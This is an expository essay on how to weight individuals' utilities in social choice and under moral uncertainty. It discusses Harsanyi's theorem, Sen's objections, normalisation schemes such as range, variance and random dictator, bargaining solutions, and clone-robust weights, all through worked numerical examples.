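This is a good argument when people are free to walk away. But in Treutlein's example player 1 has nothing to gain from any bargain, so the only question is whether player 1 should make a sacrifice. A planner who can impose a decision might reasonably think so if giving up 1 unit creates 3 for someone else and the units are comparable. A bargaining solution doesn't require us to decide whether they are.

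Sen made a related objection in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. When many people are out of work, a labourer may accept terrible wages because the alternative is to starve. Bargaining theory may predict this agreement well, but that doesn't make it just. Nash's solution even favours people who are less afraid of ending up with nothing. Suppose an employer and a worker divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if they disagree. The employer's utility is proportional to money, while the worker's is its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to the worker than the one before. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains in utility, which gives the worker a third of the money. Many people would instead take the worker's greater fear as a reason to give the worker more.

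## Treating the weights as an ethical judgement

The worker who settles for a third of the money is more cautious about gambles than the employer. We can't infer from this how much good an extra dollar would do either of them, or whose gain should count for more. Some economists and philosophers conclude that we can't settle such questions with the range, variance or any other statistic of a utility function. On their view, a planner who weights people's utilities is making an ethical judgement and has to defend it as one. Their argument grew out of a dispute about what the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem measure.

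### An ordering and the numbers that represent it

Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s and 1980s that it was mainly a "representation theorem", a result about how we can write down a ranking. John Weymark, who much later axiomatised relative utilitarianism with Karni, developed the objection in 1991. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) distinguishes two problems in this critique.

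Weymark's problem is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain only which lotteries a person prefers. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 to 1, and their expected value ranks all lotteries as she does. The square of the expected value gives the same ranking, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. But squaring is not a positive affine transformation, so a lottery's number is no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. A coin toss between 0 and 1 now gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. The squared numbers are less convenient, but they describe Ann's preferences just as accurately. If we square everyone's numbers, a weighted sum of their square roots represents the group's ranking in Harsanyi's theorem. The ranking is the same as before, so being able to write it as a plain weighted sum has no moral significance by itself.

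Sen's problem is that classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up welfare, meaning how well off people are, and nothing in the axioms implies that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare. Suppose each person's welfare in an outcome is the square of their utility. We can add to the running example an option E, which gives both people a utility of 0.6:

| | A | B | E | Coin toss between A and B |
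|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Person 2's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Expected total welfare | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |

A planner who adds utilities with equal weights chooses E, while one who adds welfare prefers A or B, even though the two planners agree about what each person prefers.

According to Mongin, only a normative claim can connect the two kinds of number. The axioms don't connect them, as Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957, and the experimental evidence mostly suggests that utilities from gambles don't match people's direct reports of how strongly they prefer things. Harsanyi disagreed. He thought the real purpose of observing choices under risk was to find out how important different things are to a person.

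### Adding welfare under risk

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the theorem by considering how a classical utilitarian would rank lotteries. A planner who adds up the welfare numbers in the table considers A and B equally good, and both better than E. If the planner's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, a coin toss between A and B is as good as A, and therefore better than E. But both people prefer E to the toss, because E gives each of them 0.6 and the toss gives each 0.5. The planner must therefore violate either the axioms or the Pareto condition.

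Their general proof has the same structure:

1. A planner ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare, and each person's welfare agrees with that person's own ranking of those outcomes.
2. The planner can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the axioms and is indifferent whenever everybody is.
3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.
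4. For certain outcomes, this weighted sum must therefore rise and fall with total welfare. If people's welfare can vary continuously and independently, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a positive affine transformation of their utility.

Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions therefore maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, even if they did not start as a utilitarian.

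This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it depends on the Pareto condition for lotteries, which a utilitarian could reject. In the example, each person would accept a welfare of 0.25 for certain instead of an even chance of 0 or 1, so they are very cautious about their own welfare. A utilitarian might think that such caution does not justify choosing E, which has a total welfare of 0.72, over a toss that is certain to produce a total of 1. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that people can reject the Pareto condition under risk, or the axioms for groups, but regard this as a different objection from Sen's.

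The defence also provides no way to set the weights. It establishes the shape of each person's welfare function, but the comparison between people comes from the welfare functions that the utilitarian planner adds in the first step. Other planners who satisfy the conditions may still give people unequal weights, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

### Sen's demand for independent weights

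Sen also asked in 1986 for an axiomatisation in which the weights don't depend on the utility functions being added. Mongin agrees that an argument for utilitarianism needs this. Classical utilitarians give everyone the same weight, whatever people's preferences are, but Harsanyi's theorem covers only one set of preferences, so it can't show that the weights would stay the same if the preferences changed. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add that a rule whose weights are functions of people's utilities is not a utilitarian rule.

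Every normalisation in the previous sections fails this test, because ranges, standard deviations and gains from a bargain all depend on people's preferences. Suppose we could measure welfare, and that Ann, who is ill, has 100 units between her worst and best outcomes, while Bob has five. Zero-one normalisation then gives a unit of Ann's welfare a twentieth of the weight of a unit of Bob's. If her illness gets worse and her worst outcome falls by another 100 units, each unit of her welfare gets half its previous weight, even though she now has more at stake.

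Absorbing the weights into the units and calling them equal doesn't help, Mongin objects, because nothing in Harsanyi's axioms justifies that choice of units.

A defender of normalisation can reply that Sen's demand makes sense only if units of welfare exist. If Ann's preferences are all we know, her weight has to change whenever somebody rescales her utilities. Suppose we keep the weights fixed anyway, and require the planner's ranking to stay the same however we rescale each person's utilities. Then only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator. Mongin proves this for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, following an earlier theorem of Sen's. If two people had positive weights, we could take two options on which they disagree and reverse the planner's ranking by multiplying the losing person's utilities by a large enough number.

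To avoid a dictator, a planner must either compare people using something other than their preferences or let the weights depend on those preferences. Sen's demand assumes the first is possible, while normalisation is for planners who think it isn't or who don't trust the results. d'Aspremont and Mongin meet the demand in the first way. Their planner starts with utility numbers for everyone, and the ranking must stay the same if people swap numbers. With a strict Pareto condition and the independence axiom, this gives everyone the same weight whatever their preferences. But the swap is fair only if a 1 for Ann represents as much welfare as a 1 for Bob, which requires someone to have already compared their welfare.

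### Reading the weights off a planner's ranking

Another reply to Sen is that the weights express the planner's own comparisons between people. The philosopher John Broome points out that a planner who can rank any two outcomes can also rank those in which Ann gains and Bob loses. Each such ranking implies a judgement about whether Ann's gain matters more than Bob's loss. Mongin broadly accepts this, and thinks the theorem is most useful as a test of consistency. For example, someone who accepts its conditions can't also refuse to compare people at all, or give absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

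On this reading, the weights are meaningful but can't guide a planner who is undecided between A and B, because they come from a complete ranking that the planner doesn't yet have. The conditions also allow any positive weights, so a planner who counts men's utilities twice as much as women's satisfies them all. Ruling this out requires a further moral premise, and Karni and Weymark openly adopt Robbins's principle of equal capacity. They therefore agree with Sen that preferences alone don't justify a set of weights. The principle is most convincing when a planner has no evidence about people's capacities. If the planner knows that Ann is in severe pain and Bob is merely bored, ignoring this requires another reason, such as distrust of officials who make these comparisons.

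Real planners will also break the Pareto condition occasionally. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that if the violations are small, some weighted sum of people's utilities still approximates the planner's utility. Suppose everyone, including the planner, has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If the planner's utility for *x* is at most ε below that for *y* whenever everyone else finds *x* at least as good as *y*, then there is a weighted sum of those people's utilities, with no negative weights, that together with a constant is always within ε/2 of the planner's utility. The converse also holds.

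One of Nascimento's examples has three outcomes. Person 1's utilities for them are 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 1 and 1. If the planner's utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, the planner prefers the third outcome to the second by 0.2, although both people are indifferent between them, so ε is 0.2. Multiplying person 2's utilities by 0.8 and adding 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Each differs from the planner's utility by 0.1, half of ε.

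This makes Harsanyi's conclusion more robust, since a planner doesn't have to respect unanimity perfectly to be close to a weighted sum. But it doesn't help us choose the weights. The approximation in the example gives person 1 a weight of 0 and person 2 a weight of 0.8, yet weights of 1 and 1.8 give exactly the same numbers if we subtract 0.9. Nascimento also notes that normalising people's utilities doesn't change which planners count as approximately utilitarian, because each weight simply changes in the opposite direction. The result therefore can't favour equal ranges over equal variances. (The planner's own scale does matter, since doubling the planner's numbers doubles ε.)

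Near-unanimity also gives people little protection. In another of Nascimento's examples, a planner copies person 1's preferences and ignores person 2. This planner violates the strong Pareto condition but satisfies its weakened version for every positive ε, because ignoring person 2 is almost the same as giving them a tiny weight.

### Comparing people's lives

If the weights are an ethical judgement, a planner could set them by comparing people's welfare directly. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, observes that people often do this to settle small questions of distribution, and nothing seems wrong with it. A parent can tell that one child's broken arm is worse than another's disappointment without knowing either child's utility function. To do the same for Ann and Bob, a planner has to know what makes a life go well, what each option would do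 to both of them, and how much pain is as bad as a given amount of boredom. People disagree about what makes a life go well and how to weigh pain against boredom, so two careful planners may arrive at different weights.

Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, the impartial observer theorem of 1953, offers a way to structure the comparison. The observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's circumstances and preferences. Let *U*(*x*, *i*) be the observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for being person *i* in outcome *x*. The theorem then has three steps:

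1. When imagining being person *i*, the observer adopts that person's preferences over lotteries. Harsanyi's name for this is the acceptance principle.
2. *U*(*x*, *i*) must therefore be a positive affine transformation of person *i*'s own utility function, *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*) + *b*ᵢ.
3. The observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each person, so the expected utility of *x* is the average of these numbers over everybody.

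The *b*ᵢ cancel, so the weights are the *a*ᵢ, which come from the observer's preferences about being one person rather than another. Suppose one policy gives Ann a 10% chance of comfort instead of severe pain, and another is certain to give Bob a pleasant afternoon instead of a dull one. If an observer who might turn out to be either of them is indifferent between the policies, the gap between Ann's pain and comfort is ten times the gap between Bob's dull and pleasant afternoons. If these were each person's worst and best outcomes, zero-one normalisation would strongly favour Bob's policy.

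The equal chances make the observer impartial, but they don't determine how bad Ann's pain is. The observer has to know what both lives are like and be able to choose between them, and another observer may find the first policy far better. Sen's objection also applies here, because *U* describes choices between gambles and we need a further reason to think it measures how good each life is. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Sen as saying that this theorem is about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense".

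### Moral uncertainty without a normalisation

Riedener gives an argument parallel to Harsanyi's for an agent who is unsure which theory of value is true. It starts with a ranking of the agent's options that takes this uncertainty into account. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition across theories, the agent must maximise expected value, and the ranking determines how the theories' units compare. Riedener defines comparisons between theories in this way, so on this view there is no separate fact about units to discover.

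To show that some comparisons must be possible, Riedener imagines an agent who is 99.9% confident that all welfare matters and 0.1% confident that only human welfare does. In one outcome, an enormous number of animals live happy lives and one human gets a pinprick. In the other, the animals live in agony and the human avoids the pinprick. Given these credences, the agent can surely judge the first outcome better. Because the two theories disagree about which outcome is better, this judgement implies something about how their units compare.

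This is convincing for extreme cases, but an agent who wants to know whether to save a human being or a thousand chickens may have no such judgement to start from. Riedener himself argues that some plausible theories can't be compared precisely. If theories only rank options, the comparison must come from a principle outside them. Riedener considers zero-one and variance normalisation, along with a third principle that gives certain terrible and neutral outcomes the same values on every theory. But on some theories, those outcomes are not terrible or neutral.

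The philosopher Jennifer Carr tries to avoid comparing theories. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr proposed in 2020 that we maximise the expected value of an option's genuine moral choice-worthiness, whatever that turns out to be. We can estimate the height of the tallest person in a room in a similar way, without knowing who it is. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that lying to a murderer is 4 units better than telling the truth, and 1% confident that it is 10 units worse. The expected advantage of lying is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 10 = 3.86 units. No theory appears in the calculation, so we don't have to convert one theory's units into another's. But the agent's beliefs must still put the 4 and the 10 on one scale, which is impossible for someone who has no idea how the wrong of lying compares with the value of a life.

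*The Hard Problem* suggests that a moral theory can be too imprecise for a single utility function, and represents such a theory by a set of them. Under one rule it discusses, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the set. We could treat the weights between people in the same way. If a planner can justify only the claim that person 1's weight is between half and twice person 2's, A and B are both permissible in the original example, while C still loses to B.

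This may be the most honest way to represent an uncertain ethical judgement, but *The Hard Problem* notes that the rule can permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available series. Suppose one policy takes 1 unit from person 1 and gives 1 unit to person 2, which is an improvement if person 1's weight is half of person 2's. A second policy gives person 1 0.9 units and takes 1.1 from person 2, which is an improvement if person 1's weight is twice person 2's. The rule lets the planner adopt both, which leaves each person 0.1 units worse off. A stricter rule allows a series of choices only if the same weights could justify all of them. That rules out adopting both policies, since the first requires person 1's weight to be no more than person 2's and the second requires it to be at least 1.22 times as large. The planner can then leave the exact weights open at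 first, but each choice may narrow the range of weights available for the next one.

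## Which probability distribution sets the scale, and whether it can be known first

A planner who does not want to judge every comparison between people can use a formula to compute the weights on their utilities, but each formula requires some information beforehand. Zero-one normalisation requires a list of the feasible outcomes, and bargaining solutions also require a disagreement point. Variance normalisation requires a weight for every option, which amounts to a full probability distribution. Circularity is therefore a risk only for scales that depend on probabilities, because the planner's choice can affect those probabilities.

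### Two kinds of probability

Even zero-one normalisation uses probabilities when options have uncertain results. For example, a planner comparing a dam with a town's other options has to know how likely the dam is to fail if the town builds it. That probability, say 10%, is the same whether or not the planner chooses the dam, so using it to normalise isn't circular. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong points out that his version of zero-one normalisation measures the range between the policies with the highest and the lowest expected utility. A wonderful outcome that is extremely unlikely under every policy therefore hardly affects the range.

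Variance also depends on the weight given to the dam itself. If this weight is the probability that the planner will choose the dam, the planner has to predict the choice before making it.

Zero-one normalisation has its own practical problem, because finding the best and worst policies can mean searching through all of them. A commenter in the same thread thinks variance is probably the best scale for a planner who can only look at a random sample. But the planner still has to choose a distribution to draw the sample from.

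A disagreement point also requires a forecast, but only of what would happen without an agreement, which doesn't depend on which agreement the parties reach. There is often a fact about this for people who can walk away, but not for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, list several candidates. The disagreement point could give every theory its lowest possible utility. It could be the result of picking a theory at random and taking the option it ranks highest. Or it could come from outside the problem, for example from doing nothing.

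The choice of candidate can change the odds of A and B in Nash's solution, but the planner can make this choice without predicting the final decision.

For variance normalisation, we can work out exactly how the distribution matters in the running example, where person 1's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights of A, B and C. Person 1's variance is *a*(1 − *a*), and person 2's is *b* + *c*/4 − (*b* + *c*/2)². Since the weights add up to 1, the difference simplifies to

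person 2's variance − person 1's variance = *c*(*b* − 3*a*)/4

The person with the smaller variance gets the larger weight. So if the distribution gives C any probability, the winner depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's. A wins if the ratio is more than three, B wins if it is less, and they tie if it is exactly three.

### Counting every option once

The simplest distribution gives every option the same weight. A and B then have equal weights, so B wins. Now suppose that B means building a library, and the planner notices that there are four possible sites, which everyone likes equally. The list now has six entries: A, four versions of B, and C. Person 1's standard deviation falls from 0.471 to 0.373 and person 2's from 0.408 to 0.382. The total for A is then 2.68 and the total for each version of B is 2.62, so A wins. (With three sites they would have tied.)

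Nobody's preferences have changed, and the planner has no important new options. It is also strange that listing the library more often makes it lose, which gives anyone who prefers A a reason to look for more building sites. Under max-mean normalisation, listing more sites helps the library instead. Each new site pulls the average towards B, so person 2's best option is only 0.25 above their mean, while person 1's is 0.83 above theirs. The library then wins by 4 to 1.2.

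Armstrong compared five scales (range, max-mean, mean-min, variance and mean absolute difference). He found that only the range is always unaffected by adding or removing a clone, which is an option that everyone values exactly as much as an existing one. He also tested the scales on worlds that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and the range, max-mean and mean-min passed, while variance and mean absolute difference failed.

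To see why, suppose rain, sun and snow are equally likely, and the planner will see the weather before acting. If it rains, the planner can give the only umbrella to Ann or to Bob, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If it is sunny, the planner can choose whether to give Ann an ice cream worth 1.2 to her. If it snows, the planner can choose whether to give Bob a coat worth 1 to him. A policy specifies what to do in each kind of weather, so there are eight policies. If the policies are weighted equally, the standard deviation of Ann's expected utility is about 0.26 and that of Bob's is about 0.24. Bob's smaller standard deviation gives his utilities the larger weight, so he gets the umbrella.

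Now suppose that on sunny days the planner will also see a passing car, equally likely to be red or blue. The decision about the ice cream can depend on the car's colour, so there are sixteen policies. Half of them give Ann an ice cream for one colour only. These policies are neither very good nor very bad for her, so they reduce her standard deviation to about 0.22. Ann now gets the umbrella, although nobody cares about the car.

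Armstrong considers this a big worry because any decision involves countless details of this kind, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. With variance normalisation and equal weights, we can't ignore them. Normalising by the range doesn't have this problem. Whatever colour the car is, Ann's best policy gives her everything she could want in every kind of weather, and her worst gives her nothing.

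### Sharing weight between similar options

Clones are a problem only if each one gets a full share of the weight, as with the switch that can be flicked to the left or to the right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, an earlier post that reports the same result about clones, suggests that we can more reasonably ignore the result if we have a measure over the options. As MacAskill explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at 3 p.m. with the left hand. On such a measure, the four library sites together count as much as one library.

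This doesn't yet tell us how much weight the library should have compared with A and C. We also need to recognise options that are almost the same. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, study this problem for any collection of items with distances between them, such as the questions in an app that recommends political parties to voters. They look for weights that treat all items symmetrically, change gradually as items move, and make similar items share their weight. A general method exists for ordinary Euclidean space.

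*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) shows that an item may not share more weight with a near neighbour than with a distant one if the near neighbour has a clone, because the two clones have to divide their share.

Such weights also depend on which space of possibilities we use. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) computes weights for answers to a question by drawing 100,000 random points from a chosen space. The first space is a cube that contains every possible combination of features. Because the cube may contain many unreasonable answers, the second space keeps only points whose features are within a factor of two of those of an observed answer. The results are robust to approximate clones in both spaces, but the two spaces need not give the same weights.

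A simple rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose the options differ only in cost, with A at $200,000, C at $600,000 and B at $800,000. Each option's weight is the share of possible budgets that are closer to its cost than to any other option's. If budgets can go up to $1 million, A gets 40% and B and C get 30% each, so B wins. If they can go up to $2 million, A gets 20%, C 15% and B 65%. B then has more than three times A's weight, so A wins. The rule handles clones perfectly, but the result depends on a maximum budget that none of the options comes close to.

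We could try to measure how similar options are without choosing features such as cost, by treating options as similar when everyone's utilities for them are similar. This works for perfect clones, because each person gives them the same utility on any scale. For other options, the distance depends on how large a unit of Ann's utility is compared with a unit of Bob's, which is what we wanted to use the weights to find out.

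### A prior from before the evidence

In *Statistical normalization methods*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead propose taking the measure from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it starts from before taking any evidence into account. A scale based on the agent's current probabilities for its options would change whenever the agent learned something or made a decision. Using the prior avoids the circularity because the agent's current choices cannot change its prior.

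The agent still needs to know the prior. Subjective Bayesians, who think rational people can start from different probabilities, regard the prior as a brute fact about the agent's psychology. Objective Bayesians think that reason restricts or even determines it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take no side, and admit that people will often have little idea where an option lies in the distribution of all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, rather than a procedure people can follow.

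This reply is reasonable for a theory of correctness, but a planner choosing between A and B needs the number. Suppose two planners agree about everyone's preferences and about all the evidence, but B is twice as probable as A under one planner's prior and four times as probable under the other's. The first chooses B and the second chooses A. Collecting more evidence can't settle their disagreement, because the scale depends on what they believed before they had any.

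It is also unclear what the prior should be a prior about. In the theorem behind the argument from voting power, the weight of an option is the prior probability that the option will be available. Availability doesn't depend on what the agent will choose, so there is no circle. But if all four library sites are available whenever one of them is, each gets the full weight of a library, and clones affect the result again. (The theorem assumes that the availability of one option is independent of the others, so it doesn't cover this case.)

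If each option is instead weighted by the prior probability that the agent will choose it, the four sites split the library's weight between them. But a prior that accurately predicted the agent's choices would have to account for how the agent normalises, which makes the method circular again. A prior that ignores how the agent normalises is fixed in advance, but then the scale depends on a prediction that the agent knows to be poor.

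A planner who adds the utilities of several people must also choose whose prior to use. Suppose we calculate each person's variance from that person's own prior. If person 1 gives A a prior probability of 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.5. If they give it 0.1, their standard deviation is 0.3 and their utilities get two thirds more weight. A person could therefore gain influence just by having always thought that their favourite option was unlikely.

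Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond that anyone who adds people's utilities already has to assume a single set of probabilities, because disagreement about probabilities causes problems for adding utilities at all. This is a good reason to use one prior for everyone, but not a reason to choose any particular prior. The choice matters more with variance normalisation. Probabilities otherwise affect only how good an uncertain option is for each person, but variance normalisation makes them also affect how much each person counts, even when the result of every option is certain.

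### The planner's own forecast

A planner could instead use the best available forecast of what will happen. An option the planner will almost certainly reject then has almost no effect on the scale, which seems right if we want people to have equal influence over real decisions. But the forecast has to include the planner's own choice.

Suppose the planner sometimes makes mistakes, so that the favoured option occurs with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The table shows what happens in the running example under different forecasts, including one in which the planner might favour either A or B:

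| Forecast for A, B and C | Person 1's standard deviation | Person 2's standard deviation | Total for A | Total for B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 3.33 | 4.19 | B |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.218 | 0.238 | 4.59 | 4.19 | A |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.218 | 0.158 | 4.59 | 6.32 | B |
| 0.2375, 0.7125, 0.05 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 2.35 | 2.35 | A or B |

B has the highest total if the planner expects to favour A or C, but A has the highest total if the planner expects to favour B. Each of the first three forecasts therefore leads to a choice that contradicts it.

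In the fourth forecast, B is exactly three times as probable as A, so the two options tie and the planner is willing to choose between them at random. The forecast comes true only if the planner favours A about 22% of the time and B about 78%. After mistakes, A then occurs with probability 0.2375 and B with 0.7125. These weights are self-consistent in the same sense as those of Nash's solution, and again the planner has to use one particular lottery even though every lottery between A and B has the same total.

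The circle therefore has a solution in this example, for a reason that applies generally. If every option always keeps some small probability, the variance of utility stays above zero for anyone who isn't indifferent, and the weights change continuously with the forecast. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that, if the planner may randomise, at least one forecast matches the probabilities that result from using it.

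But the solution relies on the planner making mistakes. A planner who never makes mistakes and is certain to choose A has to give A a probability of 1. Every utility function then has a variance of zero, so normalising would mean dividing by zero. If the planner randomises between A and B, and C never happens, both people's utility functions have the same variance whatever the odds are. Every lottery that leaves both A and B possible is then self-confirming, so the forecast no longer determines what to do.

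Now suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the planner will choose C by mistake. Then only lotteries in which B is three times as likely as A are self-confirming. If the mistake leads instead to an option D, which is worth 0.5 to person 1 and 0 to person 2, A must be three times as likely as B. The planner would never deliberately choose C or D, but a tiny probability of choosing one or the other by mistake determines whether person 1 gets their favourite option a quarter or three quarters of the time.

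This is a serious problem for using the forecast to set the scale, which was attractive because it ignored remote possibilities. Once the planner can predict their own choices well, most of the probability goes to options that tie, and the choice between them depends on the remote possibilities.

### A wish for an elephant

Other statistics lead to similar problems. A clear example comes from a preference utilitarian who wanted to scale utilities by the planner's forecast. Suppose Ann and Bob have one unit of food to share, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they get. Ann also wants a pet elephant, which would be worth 10 to her but would use up all the food.

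We start with zero-one normalisation and count the elephant as possible. Ann's utilities then run from 0 to 10 and Bob's from 0 to 1. If Ann gets a share *x* of the food, the total is √*x*/10 + √(1 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 1/101, so Ann gets about 1% of the food and the total is about 1.005. Buying the elephant gives a total of 1, so the planner doesn't buy it. Ann would have got half the food if she hadn't mentioned the elephant.

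Ann would give up all the food for a 10% chance of the elephant, so a defender of zero-one normalisation can say that food is a minor concern of hers by comparison. But she isn't going to get the elephant, and her wish for it takes nothing from Bob. Its only effect is to change her own share, which is hard to justify as fairness to her.

Using the forecast to set the scale doesn't solve this, because it makes the forecast false. A planner who is certain that there will be no elephant gives it a probability of zero and leaves it out when setting the scale. Ann and Bob then have the same range of utilities for food, so they get half each, and the total is √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. But the elephant is worth 10 on this scale, so a planner who compares all the options will buy it.

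The original proposal divides each person's utilities by their expected utility under the forecast. If the planner is certain what will happen, everyone's scaled utility for that outcome is 1. A planner that refuses to consider alternatives to the forecast could then do anything at all, which was the worry raised with the example, because whatever it planned would become the only possible outcome and get a perfect score. A planner that does consider alternatives may find one that scores higher than the forecast. Suppose there is no elephant and the planner expects to give Ann 60% of the food. After dividing Ann's utility by √0.6 and the other person's by √0.4, the total is 2 for the expected division, but about 2.04 if Ann gets 40% instead. A forecast of 60–40 therefore leads the planner to choose 40–60, and a forecast of 40–60 leads it back to 60–40. Only the equal division is the best choice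 when it is also the forecast.

With the elephant, no certain outcome confirms itself. A forecast of half the food each leads the planner to buy the elephant, but a forecast of the elephant gives Bob an expected utility of zero and hence an infinite weight. The planner has to randomise again. The only self-confirming plan buys the elephant with probability 49/99, or about 49.5%, and otherwise gives Ann 1% of the food and Bob the rest. Ann's expected utility is then 5 and Bob's is about 0.50, so Ann's utilities get about a tenth of the weight of Bob's. At these weights, buying the elephant is exactly as good as dividing the food in this way. (This is also Nash's solution if both people get 0 without an agreement.)

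Ann may be happy with an almost even chance of an elephant, but Bob loses all his food half the time because of a wish that was not supposed to affect the forecast. When there is no elephant, Ann still gets only 1% of the food.

Dividing by expected utility also depends on the zero point. The proposal assumes that we don't need to fix the zeros, which is true when we only add utilities but not when we divide by an average. Suppose we add 9 to all of Ann's utilities, which leaves her preferences unchanged. If the planner expects to divide the food equally, her expected utility is now 9.71 instead of 0.71, so her weight falls to about a fourteenth of what it was. When only food is available, the planner would then give her about 0.5% of it instead of half. If we subtract enough from her utilities, her expected utility becomes negative and the planner starts giving her what she doesn't want.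 We could set the zero at each person's worst outcome, which turns the method into mean-min normalisation, but this again requires a list of outcomes. Variance normalisation avoids the problem because adding a constant doesn't change the spread.

Perhaps the planner should make people give up other goods only for wishes that affect the outcome. Ann would then give up nothing for wanting an elephant unless she got one. But suppose Bob dislikes elephants, and the planner buys none, partly because of his dislike but mostly because they are expensive. It isn't clear whether Bob should get less food in return. In a larger group, the planner would have to answer this question for every combination of wishes that contributed to the result.

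A different solution is to give Ann and Bob half the food each and let them use it as they like. Ann's half isn't enough to get her an elephant, and nobody has to compare her wish with Bob's hunger. But this replaces the question of how to set the scale with the question of what the rules of ownership should be, and it doesn't help with decisions that affect both people at once.

### The random dictator

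The last candidate is the distribution of results we would get by picking one person at random and letting them decide everything. It avoids both the forecast and the counting of options. We can work it out from everyone's favourite options, which don't depend on how we scale anyone's utilities. A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested using this distribution to calculate the mean or variance, instead of weighting all policies equally.

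In 2019 Armstrong proposed a scale based on the same idea. A person's unit is the difference between their utility when they get their favourite option and their expected utility under the random dictator:

scaled utility = *u* / (*u* at the person's favourite − expected *u* under the random dictator)

In the running example, the random dictator chooses A or B with equal probability. Each person expects 0.5 and would get 1 from their favourite, so both units are 0.5. A and B each have a total of 2, and C has a total of 1. Adding three more sites for the library doesn't change this, because person 2 still wants a library and doesn't care where it is. (If a person has several favourites that other people value differently, we still have to decide how often that person would choose each of them.)

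If someone values every other person's favourite option as highly as their own, their unit is zero and the formula fails. Armstrong proposes giving that person's preferences absolute priority. This is less dangerous than it sounds because many options satisfy those preferences fully, including everyone else's favourites, and the planner can use the other people's utilities to choose among them.

A planner who uses the scale can choose a compromise that the random dictator never would. Suppose each of three people has a different favourite worth 1 to them, and all three value the same second choice at 0.5 and everything else at 0. Each person expects 1/3 under the random dictator, so all the units are equal. The shared second choice then has the highest total, at 1.5, compared with 1 for each favourite.

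When two people have an equal chance of being the dictator, their favourite options always tie, and only a third option can break the tie. Each person's unit is half the difference between their utilities for the two favourites, so this difference becomes 2 on both scales, however much each person cares.

Armstrong himself raises the most important objection, which arises when the chances are unequal. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in one moral theory and 10% in another, and each theory assigns utility 1 to its own best option and 0 to the other's. The random dictator follows the first theory 90% of the time, so the first theory's unit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second's is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Dividing by these units multiplies the first theory's utilities by 10 and the second's by about 1.11. Multiplying by the agent's credences then gives final weights of 9 and about 0.11. Because the credences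 affect both the units and the sum, a 9 to 1 ratio of credences becomes an 81 to 1 ratio of weights.

This can change decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case in which an agent can give either of two theories 1 and the other 0, or compromise and give both 0.7. If the theories keep equal units, the compromise is best as long as neither has more than 70% of the agent's credence. The same threshold applies to Nash's solution with credences as exponents, if disagreement gives both theories 0. On the random-dictator scale, the agent gives up the compromise once either theory has more than about 60%.

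The same thing happens with people. If ninety people want one option and ten want another, each member of the majority has nine times the weight of each member of the minority, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone an equal say. Armstrong mentions using the square roots of the credences instead. This restores weights of 9 to 1 for the two theories, but it gives different results when we split a theory into several nearly identical versions. If nine of ten equally credible theories agree, their combined weight compared with the tenth is again 81 to 1.

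People could also manipulate the scale if the planner asks them to name the option they would choose as dictator. Suppose person 1 could name an option that is worth 0.99 to them, almost as much as A, and −1 to person 2. Naming it makes the random dictator worse for person 2, which raises person 2's unit from 0.5 to 1 and halves their weight. Person 1's weight hardly changes, so A then beats B. This resembles a threat in bargaining, where one party gains by making disagreement worse for the other.

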